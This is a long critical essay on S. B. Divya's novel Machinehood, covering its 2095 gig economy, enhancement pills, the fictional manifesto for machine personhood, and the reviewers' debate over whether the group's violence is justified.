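# Machinehood: S. B. Divya's novel about machine rights and human work

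## The author, the setting and the plot

*Machinehood* is a science fiction novel by the engineer and writer S. B. Divya. Simon & Schuster published the 416-page book under its Saga Press imprint on 2 March 2021. The story takes place in 2095. Most people make a living from short-term jobs and take pills that make them faster, stronger or more attentive so they can keep working alongside machines. An armed group called the Machinehood attacks the pill business and demands legal personhood for every form of intelligence, human or artificial. On her website, Divya sums up the novel by asking whether people who refuse to see machines as human will end up seeing humans as machines.

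### Divya and the origin of the novel

Divya worked as an engineer for many years before she published any fiction. SF Encyclopedia's *Divya, S B* lists her birthplace as Pondicherry, India, and her birth year as about 1976. She described her career in *408*, a 2022 episode of the engineering podcast Embedded. At Caltech she began in astrophysics and switched halfway through to computational neuroscience, which studies how nervous systems process information. She graduated in 1996, took a master's degree at the University of California, San Diego, and spent roughly two decades in signal processing and machine intelligence. Her first internship and first job were both at medical device companies, and biotechnology has interested her ever since. She estimates that about four fifths of the AI in the novel came from personal knowledge and the rest from futurist ideas.

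Divya had planned to put off writing until she retired, but in 2013 she signed up for an online class. She did the coursework in her lunch hour or while a long simulation ran. She sold her first very short story the following February. *Runtime*, a novella of about 110 pages, came out in 2016 and got her an agent. By then she had joined Escape Pod, a weekly science fiction podcast, which she co-edited from 2017 until 2022.

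The novel grew out of a short story that Divya took to a workshop and revised, but that still did not work for her readers. She decided that she had crammed too much into thirty pages. This was around 2016 and 2017, when she was thinking a lot about AI and labour, and friends were asking how someone who worked in AI had never written a story about it. The idea changed a great deal as she expanded it into a novel, though she kept a couple of the characters. She spent several weeks developing their world, then began drafting with little more than the basic beats of a plot. She told Embedded that the draft was "a catastrophe of epic proportions", and she rewrote the whole book about three times.

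### The world of 2095

Divya's future is hot and crowded but not ruined. *Ian Mond Reviews Machinehood by S.B. Divya* (Mond, 2021) describes a world where climate change has left parts of the planet uninhabitable and most people live in high-density towers. Machines do most of the chores and much of the work. Bots are robots built for physical tasks, and agents are personal assistants that exist only as software. Both run on weak artificial intelligence (WAI), which in the novel means a capable machine mind that is not sentient. People fear the arrival of sentient artificial intelligence (SAI), which they believe does not exist yet.

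Engineers usually contrast weak AI, such as a program that can do little besides play chess, with strong AI, which can apply what it learns from one kind of task to another. Divya dropped the term "strong AI." She told the podcast Embedded that the vocabulary would surely have changed by 2095, and that "sentience" is closer to what the public has in mind when it thinks of AI. One of the hosts said that if he had an assistant as able as the novel's weak AIs, he would think strong AI had already arrived. Divya agreed that the standard keeps shifting.

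In the novel's 2095, people take pills all day. Each pill is a capsule of tiny machines and drugs. Flows sharpen concentration, zips speed up the body, buffs add strength and juvers speed healing, while a daily dose protects against engineered diseases. Divya got the idea after reading climatologists and epidemiologists who expected a warming climate to bring more pandemics this century. She reasoned that long supply chains would deliver medicine too slowly, so households would start making their own. Funders are rich individuals who pay for the development of new pills and profit from them.

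Swarms of microdrones film nearly everything, and strangers who like what they see drop small sums into a person's public tip jar. Protesters stage attacks on funders, who hire bodyguards called shields, and the fights double as performances. Hardly anyone dies, and Kirkus Reviews calls the arrangement theatre. In a passage that the novelist Gautam Bhatia quotes in his review for Strange Horizons, a shield named Hassan explains the business logic: human shields cost more, but the public feels bad when they get hurt and sees their pain as a penalty for the client.

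### The killing and the ultimatum

The first chapter, reprinted in part in Scroll.in's *Humans compete with AI in this science fiction novel set in 2095*, opens with Welga Ramírez stopping during her morning run in Chennai to ask a vendor-bot for black coffee. It gives her something the colour of mud. A human vendor explains that the bot took her for a local because of her brown skin and dark hair. Johny (2024), in *Envisioning Posthuman India*, reads this as racial bias built into a product.

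Welga, whose given name is Olga, is a shield with Platinum Shield Services. Such steady employment is rare, and she has three months left on her contract, after which she hopes to earn money by cooking. According to Publishers Weekly's *Machinehood*, she enjoys performing for the drones and adds stylish moves to her fights. She used to serve in an elite unit of the US Marines, and she still has the military's implants for sound, vision and network access, along with a permanent blood monitor. According to reader reviews on Goodreads' *Machinehood* page, she left because her unit went out on what amounted to a suicide mission and the president then disowned it. Her closest confidant apart from her partner, Connor, is her agent, Por Qué, which speaks to her through a microscopic implant in her ears. Late in the book, she tells Por Qué that it may be one of her best friends.

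Her client is Briella Jackson, a prominent funder. Attackers kill Jackson in broad daylight, in front of Welga, as others strike several more funders. The killers appear to be part human and part machine, which nobody has seen before. Welga takes a tissue sample from one of them before it destroys itself, and the sample gives governments their first real evidence about the attackers.

The Machinehood claims responsibility for the attacks and demands that all production of pills and drugs stop by 19 March, one week away, or the group will stop it by force. *Beyond the Organic* (Akhtar, Falgaroo and Hussain, 2024) quotes the smaller text beneath the threat, which calls for an end to the distinction between organic and inorganic intelligence. The text says that "All of us are intelligent machines" and that all deserve the rights of a person. The group explains its reasons at length in the Machinehood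 Manifesto. Divya opens chapters with extracts from it, and the one before the coffee scene is dated 20 March 2095, a day after the deadline.

The demand frightens people because they depend on the daily doses to stay alive, and illness spreads as production slows. They also suspect that a sentient AI has finally appeared and is about to take over, and thousands destroy their own bots. The US government instead believes the Machinehood is a front for the al-Muwahhidun, a reclusive power in the Maghreb whose caliph is known to favour the voluntary modification of human bodies. A former commander asks Welga to return to intelligence work. She distrusts the government that betrayed her, but she agrees because she wants Jackson's killers stopped.

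### Nithya's inquiry

Divya tells a smaller part of the story through Nithya, who is married to Welga's brother Luis and lives in Chennai with him and their daughter, Carma. Nithya helps to design juvers for Synaxel Technologies on contract and is paid only when she works. She has no implants and relies on external devices, doses of flow and an agent she calls Sita.

Early in the book, Nithya discovers that she is pregnant. Pregnant women cannot use flow, so the pregnancy threatens her place on an important project, and she remembers that she lost a year of professional experience when Carma was born. Her gynaecologist tells her that she cannot simply end the pregnancy, because Luis is a legal resident of Arizona, where the law requires a husband's consent. Luis is a devout Christian who dislikes the idea of abortion. Akhtar and colleagues recount that Nithya has an abortion in secret and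 feels guilty afterwards. In Johny's reading, Luis values her freedom to choose because he loves and respects her.

The two women's stories join through Welga's health. Welga has taken zips for years and now has muscle spasms that are getting stronger and more frequent. Her mother, a researcher, died, as Welga knows, from the effects of pills she used to sharpen her thinking. Welga asks her sister-in-law, Nithya, to find out what is wrong with her. Nithya investigates the pills and finds evidence of serious wrongdoing in how companies make them. Her attempts to learn more are blocked at first, but they eventually lead her to Josephine Lee, a former conscientious objector, and from Lee to the Machinehood. Nithya, working from home, finds the link between the group and the pills, rather than the intelligence services.

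### The blackout

The world does not meet the deadline. A speaker who goes by the name Dakini then tells the public, "We're human and AI and bot, all coexisting in one body." Dakini accuses humanity of continuing to make and consume the pills and to rely on the slave labour of WAIs and bots, and says it will now face the promised consequences.

The communications network goes down. For Welga this is a private loss as well as a military problem, because she has always kept live feeds of her family and friends in the corner of her vision and checked them before every mission. In Chennai, a funding freeze shuts the private schools that WAIs run. Carma, who is used to AI toys, now has only toys that don't move, and she begs to visit a friend. Nithya cannot bear to let her outside without a swarm to watch over her. In a short essay for the novelist Mary Robinette Kowal's website, *My Favorite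 Bit*, Divya picks out the moment when the child calls that there is no more school today and the mother thinks, in Tamil fashion, "Aiyo! Now what?" She wrote the scene about three years before the book came out, before the Covid school closures, drawing on her own experience of trying to write code on a deadline beside a sick child.

### Eko-Yi, Ao Tara and the ending

The search takes Welga to Eko-Yi, one of the space stations that have multiplied by 2095, each with its own small culture. Its residents are neo-Buddhists who recycle, tend greenhouses and grow their own vegetables. Neo-Buddhism in the novel is a discipline of peaceful living that extends equal regard to everything that exists and has little to do with gods. Connor has been interested in it since early in the book. On the station, Welga argues with its followers about the Machinehood's ethics and learns how life in very low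 gravity has changed the ways human and robotic bodies can join. One resident, Clemens, says she fears that the richest people on Earth will turn humanity against machines and rule both.

Divya practises no religion, but she grew up with Hindu and Buddhist philosophy. In both, a human can come back as something non-human, and she told Embedded that this encourages reverence towards all objects, alive or not. She found it easy to go from there to respecting robots and software.

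The leader of the community is a monk, Ao Tara, formerly Josephine Lee. Lee's journals, which the novel reproduces, explain the change. Her Uncle Phil picked fruit in a mech-suit, a powered frame that connects to the wearer's body. Before he died, he had weeping sores at the insertion points, his nerves barely worked, and the smell was so bad that she could hardly stay in the room. She writes that he went through all of it to pick fruit faster, and says, "I hate the world we live in." In another entry, she is thinking about having a baby when she hears that the new focus drug she has been taking may raise the risk of fetal anomalies, especially in older mothers. Her son, Jun-ha, also died. Akhtar and colleagues attribute both deaths to the harmful effects of pills and treat them as the reason Lee left her old life behind, as though it had belonged to someone else, and became a dakini.

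"Dakini" is an old Buddhist word. The novel explains that it refers to outstanding female practitioners and to an enlightened principle beyond the division into male and female. Divya's characters use it for a being that combines human, AI and bot in a single body, and Ao Tara describes such beings as agender. In keeping with the name, she teaches that Western thought divides the world into pairs such as mind and body or human and machine, whereas the universe works on a spectrum. She wants every intelligence to have the chance to leave those divisions behind, as far as it is comfortable. Akhtar and colleagues take her to be the Dakini who announced the penalty, while Johny discusses Dakini and Ao Tara as two characters.

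Ao Tara eventually surrenders and returns to Earth to save her daughter, also a dakini, who is held captive there. The StoryGraph reviewer cythera15 adds two points that the scholars don't mention: others persuade Ao Tara to do "the right thing" without much difficulty, and part of the Machinehood's violence turns out to have been one individual's mistake.

Welga sets out to destroy the Machinehood, but the conflict looks more complicated to her as she learns more about it. Near the end she becomes a dakini herself. The journalist Alexis Ong writes that readers may call this a transformation or an evolution, depending on their views on bioethics. Akhtar and colleagues consider her future open because the last pages leave it unclear whether she is now a machine with a human consciousness or a human with mechanical parts.

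The political outcome is less clear. Neither Akhtar and colleagues nor Johny describe a treaty, law or court ruling that grants machines the rights the manifesto demands. Johny describes Welga envisioning a world changed for the better, not one that has already changed. One disappointed reader on Goodreads complains that the book chooses reform over revolution, and another says that the conflict peters out. These informal reviews don't give the terms of any settlement, but they at least agree with the scholars that the Machinehood does not win by force. The novel closes on Welga's view of land and space, neither of which shows any divisions: "The haze of atmosphere faded into blackness with no clear boundary."

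## Work, pills and machines in the novel's economy

The Machinehood attacks the pill business because the labour market of 2095 depends on it. Divya describes that market across the manifesto extracts, Welga's thoughts and Nithya's household worries, so the reader has to put some of it together.

### How people earn a living

In its manifesto, the Machinehood divides the history of work into technological ages, from stone tools to home biotechnology. After each big advance, a few people accumulate wealth, and then a political correction, sometimes bloody, spreads power out again. The correction at the end of the Digital Age broke up corporations and put the individual first. The Machinehood grants that people now move between jobs and countries more freely than ever, but says paid work has become unstable. People once worked their own land, later served one wealthy family or corporation for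 life, then stayed in jobs for a few years at a time, and now do half a dozen small jobs in a day.

Firms still exist, but they no longer seem to have lasting ties with their workers. Platinum Shield Services employs Welga, and Synaxel hires Nithya on contract. Welga expects Platinum to drop her at thirty-five because it cares at least as much about youth and looks as about fitness, and her bosses already have her training her replacement. Wolfe (2021), in *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews Machinehood by S.B. Divya*, places the novel in a long line of robot stories, which were about capital exploiting labour in the 1920s and machines displacing workers in the 1950s. He thinks Divya touches on both themes and calls her book essentially the first machine uprising of the gig economy.

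The manifesto divides human workers into designers, who live by their thinking, and gigsters, who live on short, low-skilled jobs. It also divides machines into AIs, which do knowledge work, and bots, which work in the physical world. The Machinehood rejects both divisions and blames an oligarchy of funders and governors, who keep their power as long as the labour forces compete. Even designers can be financially insecure. Nithya designs drugs, but she and Luis have only enough savings for a few lean months. In a passage that Akhtar and colleagues quote, she reflects that many contractors don't have even that.

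Many people no longer do the work themselves. In his Strange Horizons review, Bhatia quotes Welga's memory of how this happened. Manual workers like her father wore exoskeletons, virtual-reality visors and touch-sensitive gloves to operate machinery, while researchers like her mother took drugs to think better. When that stopped being enough, people became bot-nannies, "glorified babysitters" who accompany the machines that do the work. In the first chapter, Welga checks her father's video feed and sees him walking beside a type of bot she doesn't recognise, presumably on the way to a gig.

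Tips fill some of the gaps. Welga complains aloud about her coffee, partly in case a viewer knows a better vendor, and hopes that her birthday and a famous client will bring in money. She picks a mid-priced outfit that ought to earn back its cost. A few admirers approve, one tips her a small coin, and a man in Kentucky tells her to cover up. Bhatia sees here a market society where buying and selling have spread even to protest. Tips also depend on being visible to the cameras. Nithya works at home in Chennai, where local custom keeps the camera swarms out of private rooms, so she probably has little chance of earning tips from her work.

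### The loop between pills and machines

The Machinehood summarizes its manifesto's main economic argument as "We are trapped in a vicious cycle of self-destructive progress." As machines improve, people who live from gig to gig have to keep up. They take pills to out-think the machines and fuse mech-suits to their bodies to carry, run or endure like them. Their better performance then pushes designers to build machines that are faster, stronger and smarter still. People also train machines, often ones that will replace them.

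This harms workers' bodies, even though the oligarchy says the products are safe. The novel shows the harm mainly through Welga's spasms and the condition of Josephine Lee's uncle before he died. According to the Indian magazine Open (2022), taking a pill unsuited to one's body can also cause a painful death, and overusing cybernetics eventually kills a person's organic tissue.

The Machinehood concedes that biotechnology has so far let people keep their economic worth and survive. That makes pills hard to quit, since a worker who stops taking them loses gigs at once, while the damage from continuing may take years to show. This may be why the group demands that all production stop on one day instead of simply urging people to give up pills.

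The same race sets workers against one another. Welga has more electronics in her body than almost anyone, but her replacement, the twenty-four-year-old Jady Ammanuel, has newer implants with more sensors and finer control over the effects of pills. Welga thinks, "I'm obsolete in every way." In the military, where she used to work, the president withdrew all combat personnel after her unit's disastrous mission and sent bots to the front instead.

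The second half of the loop is less convincing than the first. The novel shows many people damaging themselves to match machines, but the claim that enhanced people push designers to build better machines rests largely on assertions in the manifesto. Employers would presumably want better bots even if nobody took pills, so enhancement may speed up the race without sustaining it.

### Coffee, cooking and a pregnancy

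In the coffee scene, an unenhanced person outdoes a machine. The vendor-bot classifies coffee with very little milk as black coffee. Across the road, a grey-haired vendor with metal pots, basic burners and a sagging plastic roof looks at Welga's nose and cheeks, sees no gold jewellery or *pottu* (a forehead mark), and works out that she is foreign. "They work faster, but human is smarter," the vendor says in the Scroll.in extract. The vendor has also noticed that it is her birthday and refuses payment, so Welga has her agent send a tip worth twice the local price of a coffee.

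The scene supports the vendor's boast about human intelligence, since the vendor wins the customer by being attentive, but it doesn't show that the vendor's living is secure. A designer could presumably teach the next bot to look for a *pottu*, and the vendor's reward for the better service is a gift that Welga did not have to send.

Welga's own business plan takes the opposite approach. Automated kitchens cook fast for their owners' convenience, but she thinks the best food, such as her favourite mango *molé*, needs hours. She wants to fund a group of chefs to design slow recipes, and she lists the coffee vendor as a possible contributor. To compete with the kitchens, the chefs will take pills that speed up their movements and raise their stamina. She calls the idea slow-fast-food. Her plan starts with something people do well and machines do badly, but it has the chefs compete on speed,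 where machines are strongest.

*An Unexamined Dystopia in "Machinehood"*, in the Chicago Review of Books, calls this a nightmarish prospect for anyone who has worked in food service and takes it as a warning sign that no character objects. The complaint is fair. The manifesto condemns the practice in general terms, but Welga hopes to change the world with a kitchen whose workers take the same drugs as those in every other workplace. Her attitude is at least believable in someone who has taken zips for years and considers them ordinary equipment.

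Nithya's case shows what happens when a worker can't take the pills. She is a biogeneticist and, as Mond points out, her family's only earner, because Luis is out of work. She relies on a pill, flow, to do her job, which is improving pills. Her position fits the manifesto's claim that those who can afford enhancement use it either to work beside machines or to design more enhancement. Once she is pregnant she has to do without flow, which puts her income at risk well before any baby arrives. She ends up using every free minute to work unaided, partly to make up for someone else's absence.

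The novel's technology makes parts of her life easier without removing these pressures. Mond mentions that she can remodel her flat almost instantly with a smart metal called blox, but the Chicago reviewer notes that she still has to decide when she can pay for air conditioning or the dishwasher. Being unable to get pregnant looks like an advantage in an economy that rewards constant availability. Welga had herself sterilised, which her military service allowed, and on some days Nithya envies her that freedom.

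### Divya's reasons for imagining it this way

Divya began developing the ideas in 2016 and wrote the first draft in 2017. In Purple Pencil Project's *Writing has always recharged me…*, she recalls working in technology, seeing machine learning and automation advance, and often hearing conversations about the future of human work.

In Literary Hub's *How Long Are We Really Going to Distinguish Between Humans, Cyborgs*, the interviewer Rob Wolf asks why the people of 2095 don't let the bots do the work while they make art. He compares their competition to invent new drugs and mech-suits to an arms race. Divya replies that during the automation of the 1910s, 1920s and 1930s, people said factories, tractors and dishwashers would free everyone for art and leisure. Instead, she says, people now work harder than ever. Henry Ford introduced a forty-hour week so that his employees would have weekends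 to spend money, and many jobs now expect fifty or sixty hours. She thinks that as long as growth and productivity are an economy's goals, people will use new technology to produce more and won't gain free time.

This claim is about economic incentives and doesn't depend on how clever the machines become. It explains why nobody in the novel seems to expect the bots to bring leisure. It doesn't by itself explain why all of society would put up with the result, and the dispute over the book's politics begins with that question.

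The novel's pills draw on laboratory research. Scientists are developing smart pills, electromechanical devices small enough to enter the bloodstream, which might clear arteries or cross from the blood into the brain. Most of this work has medical aims, but Divya observes that necessities can turn into commodities. In her future, biotechnology drives the economy much as transistors and the internet drove the digital one. She adds that people take the pills partly to collaborate with machines, a motive almost absent from the manifesto's account of competition.

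Divya chose pills for a commercial reason. In Cosmic Log's *‘Machinehood’ casts humanhood in a new light* (2021), she doubts the business prospects of Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, because doctors treat surgery as nearly the last resort, and she says a mass market needs a product that people can ideally just ingest. Asked whether she would take such pills herself, she said she "100% would", since her own body fails her fairly often.

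Divya is similarly reluctant to condemn the gig economy. In the Embedded podcast episode *Room In Your Heart for Your Robot*, one of the hosts said she had thought the tip jars belonged in the "bad bucket". Divya replied that she hadn't meant to put them there. She had extended two trends she already saw, the spread of gig work and the pressure to make money from hobbies, daily life and everything one posts online. She wasn't praising the result either, but wanted readers to ask how they would feel if it became an acceptable way to live.

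### Unions, welfare and the role of funders

The Chicago reviewer finds that restraint inadequate and thinks it strange that a novel about automation and labour injustice doesn't mention any labour organisation or welfare policy. Apart from the Machinehood, nobody in the book considers the root causes of the system's problems. The reviewer also thinks the word "funders" implies that rich people create everyone else's jobs, an idea the characters appear to accept. Other science fiction has gone further. Cory Doctorow has imagined economies that run on reputation after scarcity ends, and Kim Stanley Robinson has redesigned finance to protect the planet.

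The complaint about funders is only partly right. Welga guards them for a living, hopes to fund chefs herself, and doesn't seem to question the arrangement. But the Machinehood names funders as part of the oligarchy that sets workers against machines, and Wolfe sees funders as speculators who gain great wealth and influence from pills. The novel does contain an attack on the job-creator idea, though it comes from the people Welga spends much of the story hunting.

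The absence of unions and welfare is harder to explain away. The manifesto proposes neither. It describes exploitation in terms of class, then asks for legal personhood, self-determination and an end to the ownership of intelligent beings. It isn't clear that any of these would help Nithya pay her electricity bill during a pregnancy.

Bhatia reads the novel more generously, through economic historian Karl Polanyi's idea of a "double movement" in market societies, in which markets spread into more and more of life and society pushes back to protect itself. He sees a similar pattern in the novel and treats the Machinehood as one channel for the backlash. He also thinks the world of 2095 has so much inertia that alternatives seem impossible, and he reads the characters' failure to imagine a different economy as part of what Divya is portraying.

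The manifesto's own history, in which wealth concentrates and a correction follows, fits this pattern closely. It includes a correction that went wrong, when the break-up of corporations led to the gig economy. Divya told Open about a similar cycle in which governments pass strict laws about what people may do to their bodies, people find ways around them, the laws loosen, some people come to harm, and regulation returns.

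Polanyi's examples of society pushing back, though, included trade unions and factory laws, which the reviewer finds missing from the novel. If the novel is a Polanyian story, the ordinary means of self-protection have disappeared and an armed group has taken their place. That could be a deliberate and frightening idea, but it would be easier to believe if a character remembered unions or explained what had happened to them.

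Divya's politics are less resigned than her characters'. She told Open that she worries about how labour is treated today and that society will need radical changes, "like free college or universal basic income", to cope with the technology of the coming decades. A basic income would weaken the loop at its first step, because people could refuse a gig, or a pill, and still eat. Her remark shows that she thinks the gig economy can be fixed, but it doesn't answer the objection to the book, because nobody in the novel proposes such changes.

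### Divya's forecast of personal agents

Divya told Embedded in 2022 that agents like the novel's would probably exist within thirty years, and perhaps "much, much sooner", because the home assistants sold by Google, Amazon and Apple were getting better at understanding context. In 2021, she had told Cosmic Log that such an assistant was the invention she missed most when she stopped writing. Readers disagreed about how advanced the fictional agents were. The Chicago reviewer found them little better than Siri or Alexa, while one of Embedded's hosts would have called them strong AI.

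In the first chapter, Por Qué works out the average local price of a coffee and pays double, keeps a list of possible business partners, filters make-up styles by face, skin tone and budget, and reminds Welga when she is due at work. Welga wonders whether a sentient AI would advise her against a dramatic look. She is sure that Por Qué, though it has improved since she was seventeen, would never take the initiative as a person would.

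## The manifesto's case for machine rights

The Machinehood thinks no human has the right to rank minds the way Welga ranks her agent, Por Qué. It gives its reasons in a manifesto of 35 short paragraphs, which Divya has also published in full online. The early paragraphs discuss competition between workers and machines. The rest argue for the machines themselves, list seven articles of rights and end with a threat.

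### The argument

The Machinehood circles around its argument more than it builds it, but the text comes down to five premises:

1. Intelligence is a spectrum that includes animals and machines and runs past human capacity. Humans have no special right to decide where on it a mind becomes a person.
2. Nobody may exploit an intelligence for gain without its consent. A horse or a cow can't give legal consent, which is no excuse for using it.
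3. WAIs belong on the spectrum. Many match a small animal in general ability, and agents and bots have overtaken pets, though in different skills.
4. Designers gave machines no wish for independence, reproduction or self-improvement. Owners can't use the missing wish as an excuse, since slaveholders also kept people in bodily health while denying them all three.
5. Lawmakers have already stretched personhood to cover corporations and environmental bodies, so they can stretch it again.

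The group concludes that people must stop owning machines and that the law must treat every intelligence as a person.

The Machinehood acknowledges that most people don't accept the second premise. It calls the exploitation of animals a "tremendous blind spot" that only a few religions and campaigners have noticed, and it cites the Jain rule of *ahimsa*, which forbids injuring or enslaving any living being. But people do accept that human slavery was atrocious, and the group asks them to extend that judgment.

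The manifesto also calls for an end to animal farming, because factories can grow meat from cells, and to the mass killing of insects, because engineered diseases now do far more harm than natural ones. But it allows eating an animal that has lived in a natural environment and dies a compassionate death near the end of its life. That exception is hard to reconcile with declaring the same animal a legal person.

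The fifth premise also proves less than the group needs. Corporations show that something that isn't human can be a legal person, but shareholders own corporations, so the precedent doesn't show that a legal person can't be owned.

The Machinehood also argues that people who work beside machines have to ignore their natural feelings for the machines, and that this habit dulls their empathy for one another. This could be true even if machines had no interests. The group gives no evidence for it, but the novel's crowds, who tip bodyguards for getting hurt, make it at least plausible.

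### The seven articles

The declaration of rights turns the argument into law:

1. A being is intelligent if it can sense its surroundings, follow non-linear rules and revise them in light of what its actions bring about.
2. Intelligence comes in degrees, and every form of it deserves self-determination.
3. If an intelligence has no rules for self-determination, it must receive an upgrade that adds them.
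4. Every intelligence has the legal rights and privileges of a person. Local government must provide a representative for any that can't speak for itself in court.
5. Every intelligence has a right to exist without persecution or slavery.
6. No intelligence may own another.
7. Where local government doesn't respect these rights, an intelligence may secure them "by any means necessary."

Divya told Open that she studied several famous manifestos, among them the *Communist Manifesto*, the UN's declaration of human rights and the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber. The UN text, from 1948, seems closest to the Machinehood's manifesto. It prohibits slavery and gives everyone recognition as a person before the law, and its preamble warns that people without legal protection may turn to rebellion "as a last resort." The Machinehood also rebels, but not as a last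 resort. Like the Machinehood, Kaczynski wrote in numbered paragraphs and killed people, but he wanted to destroy industrial technology, whereas the Machinehood wants to give some of it rights.

Divya also read Donna Haraway's 1985 essay *A Cyborg Manifesto*, which rejects rigid boundaries between human and animal and between human and machine. Haraway uses the cyborg, a hybrid of organism and machine, to imagine a feminist politics without these divisions. Divya sees the essay as a product of 1980s feminism and its desire to break free of social constraints. The Machinehood shares Haraway's dislike of boundaries but hopes to achieve its aims through courts and legal status.

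The novel opens with the manifesto's last three articles. Fran Wilde, in MPR News' *'Machinehood' upgrades Asimov's 3 laws of robotics*, reads them as a challenge to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws, which first appeared in fiction in 1942. Asimov's robots must not harm humans, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and may protect themselves only when neither duty forbids it. Wilde thinks Divya replaces this subservience with the idea that intelligent beings deserve respect and life. The lists differ most at the end, where Asimov puts a robot's survival last, while the Machinehood permits force and makes no exception to protect humans.

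Wolfe goes back further, to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which premiered in January 1921. He thinks the manifesto extracts could be documents from Čapek's robot revolution, down to the droning tone. He considers Divya's most pointed question newer, since she asks whether AIs and people will really differ in the long run, not which is superior. The play also bears on the third article. One of Čapek's scientists alters some robots to make them more like people, and that change leads to the revolt.

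### Who counts as intelligent

Horton (2023), in *Machinehood, by S. B. Divya*, considers the meaning of intelligence a key issue in the book and notes that the Machinehood defines it broadly. Divya never applies the definition to a set of cases, so the verdicts below are an interpretation. Engineers call a rule linear when its output is proportional to its input. Any rule with a threshold or a branch is non-linear, so almost all software follows non-linear rules.

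| | Senses its surroundings | Follows non-linear rules | Revises its rules after outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor-bot | Yes, it hears orders and sees customers | Yes | Not in the scene, where it repeats its mistake |
| Por Qué | Yes, through Welga's devices | Yes | Probably, since she has improved over eighteen years |
| A dog | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A language model with fixed weights | Only through the text or other data it receives | Yes | Not in its weights, though it can adjust within a conversation |

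Nearly everything depends on the last column. The vendor-bot sticks to its version of black coffee when Welga complains. If it stores her complaint and serves the next foreigner differently, it qualifies as a person. If it doesn't, it may be only an appliance. The Machinehood says that nearly every machine of 2095 contains some adaptive intelligence, so it would probably assume that the bot qualifies. It is also unclear whether Por Qué qualifies. Her first version ran on a palm-sized device, and her improvement may have come from a manufacturer's updates rather than her own experience.

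A language model generates text using millions or billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights according to results, which looks like the adaptation in the first article. Once developers freeze the weights, the model can still respond to a correction made earlier in the same conversation, but the correction has no lasting effect. On a strict reading, a company could exclude a machine from the declaration by stopping it from learning. The compulsory upgrade wouldn't prevent this, because it covers only beings that already count as intelligences.

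None of the three conditions mentions pain, pleasure or experience. A dog meets them because it can learn, and its capacity to suffer is irrelevant. A household thermostat also meets them if it senses the temperature, switches on at a threshold and changes its schedule when people override it. The fourth article doesn't grade rights by capacity, so it gives the thermostat the same legal standing as its owner, even though the Machinehood could argue that a thermostat sits very low on the spectrum. Elsewhere in the manifesto, the group ties intelligence to "an intentional thought process," which might exclude the thermostat, but it never reconciles the two definitions.

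The humans of 2095 look for sentience instead. In the first chapter, Welga watches a popular video of Mojo, a minder-bot that answers a small boy's endless questions with what sounds like affection and exasperation. The video is captioned as showing the first emergent AI. She assumes that a machine rights group faked it, and asks who corroborated the recording and who designed and funded the bot. Her caution is sensible if the test is sentience, since a short clip is easy to stage. Under the Machinehood's definition, Mojo would only need to learn from the boy to qualify.

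### Freedom for a mind that wants nothing

A machine that doesn't want independence may not lose anything by being owned. The Machinehood replies that humans are to blame for this, because they build AIs to solve human problems and withhold any sense of self-fulfilment from them. It argues that humans then treat enslaving AIs as acceptable until the machines want to be free.

The reply works well against an owner who has suppressed a wish, but less well for the vendor-bot. Someone raised in slavery to want nothing else still has human capacities that the upbringing stunted. As far as anyone can tell, the vendor-bot has no such hidden capacities, and its designers didn't deprive an existing mind of anything. The group says that WAIs have enough motivation to carry out their tasks, so perhaps the bot wants to sell coffee, which its owner can easily let it do.

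The third article is meant to close the gap by giving every mind the missing capacity. This conflicts with the group's own rule about consent, because a machine can't agree to an upgrade before it can decide for itself. The closest thing to an answer in the manifesto is a comparison with children, whom people create but have no right to own. Parents do shape children without asking them first, but a child grows towards independence anyway, while a WAI would stay as it is unless someone rewrote it.

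Divya told Embedded that a robot vacuum cleaner taking in new features would be like someone waking up with new sense organs, and said, "You're not going to be the same person." If that is right, a large enough upgrade may replace the machine it was supposed to free. Ao Tara is gentler than the article. In a speech that Akhtar and colleagues quote, she offers every intelligence the chance to transform "to whatever degree they're comfortable with." An offer makes more sense than a duty, though a mind with no preferences couldn't accept it.

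The comparison with slavery has the same weakness. In a passage that Johny quotes, Dakini says that humans who owned slaves found ways to justify it and to dehumanise them. This is a good reason to distrust owners who decide whether their own property has rights, and the Machinehood is right that owners benefit from denying those rights. But it doesn't show that the owners are wrong about a particular machine. Someone who says that a coffee machine doesn't suffer or want freedom may be telling the truth, whereas slaveholders lied about people who did both and often fought to be free.

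The manifesto's case is stronger where it concerns human workers, because readers can be disgusted by how those workers are treated without having a theory of machine minds. In a Strange Horizons review, Bhatia attributes the wish to redraw the line between human and machine to disgust at a world that makes people destroy their bodies for work.

### Whether the killings follow

The Machinehood says it would prefer a peaceful transfer of power. But it expects people to refuse to give up their ownership of other minds, as they have in the past, and concludes that only force will win machines their rights. It ends the manifesto by telling humans to "stand with the Machinehood or render yourselves extinct."

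The manifesto's premises don't by themselves justify killing funders. Funders are intelligent beings, so the fifth article protects them too, and *ahimsa* forbids killing anyone. The group concedes that no reasonable person expects to get through life without harming others, but its example is the bacteria that die inside a religious ascetic, which is very different from murdering Briella Jackson. To justify her death, the group would have to show that peaceful methods had failed, which it only asserts, and that killing funders would free machines, which it hardly tries to show.

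The seventh article also permits force only after local government has failed to act. The manifesto is dated about a week after the first killings, so governments had little chance to obey its articles before people died. The Machinehood could say that the public had dismissed machine rights groups for years. But its ultimatum demands an end to pill and drug production, which wouldn't by itself free any bots and would take daily protection against disease away from millions of people who had no part in the decision.

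Hugo Book Club Blog's *The Humanity Of Machinehood* (2021) finds the antagonist compelling because her side is easy to understand, even though the tactics are unacceptable. The review praises Divya for leaving open whether the terrorism improved human lives. Horton is less satisfied, and thinks Divya neglects the meaning of "violence" and could have more vigorously questioned the group's right to impose its views without negotiation. His complaint seems fair, because a novel can leave the results of terrorism uncertain and still examine whether its characters had any right to use it.

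### Divya's own views

Divya shares the group's questions more than its answers. She told Literary Hub that the novel let her ask when people will grant rights to the machines that do so much unpaid work for them. When a host of Embedded asked whether people would treat robots like slaves until the robots overthrew them, she said she hoped not. She thinks people could prevent an uprising by discussing ethical duties, ownership and liability while engineers are still trying to build sentience.

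Divya's respect for machines comes partly from the Hindu and Buddhist ideas she grew up with. She contrasts them with human exceptionalism, the Abrahamic belief that God made people special, and blames that belief for much of the behaviour whose consequences people face today. In Cosmic Log, she also cites Japanese Shinto, in which even a rock has value and deserves a certain respect. The Shinto view is broader than the manifesto's, since a rock doesn't sense or learn. It also requires less, because people can revere a rock without giving it legal representation.

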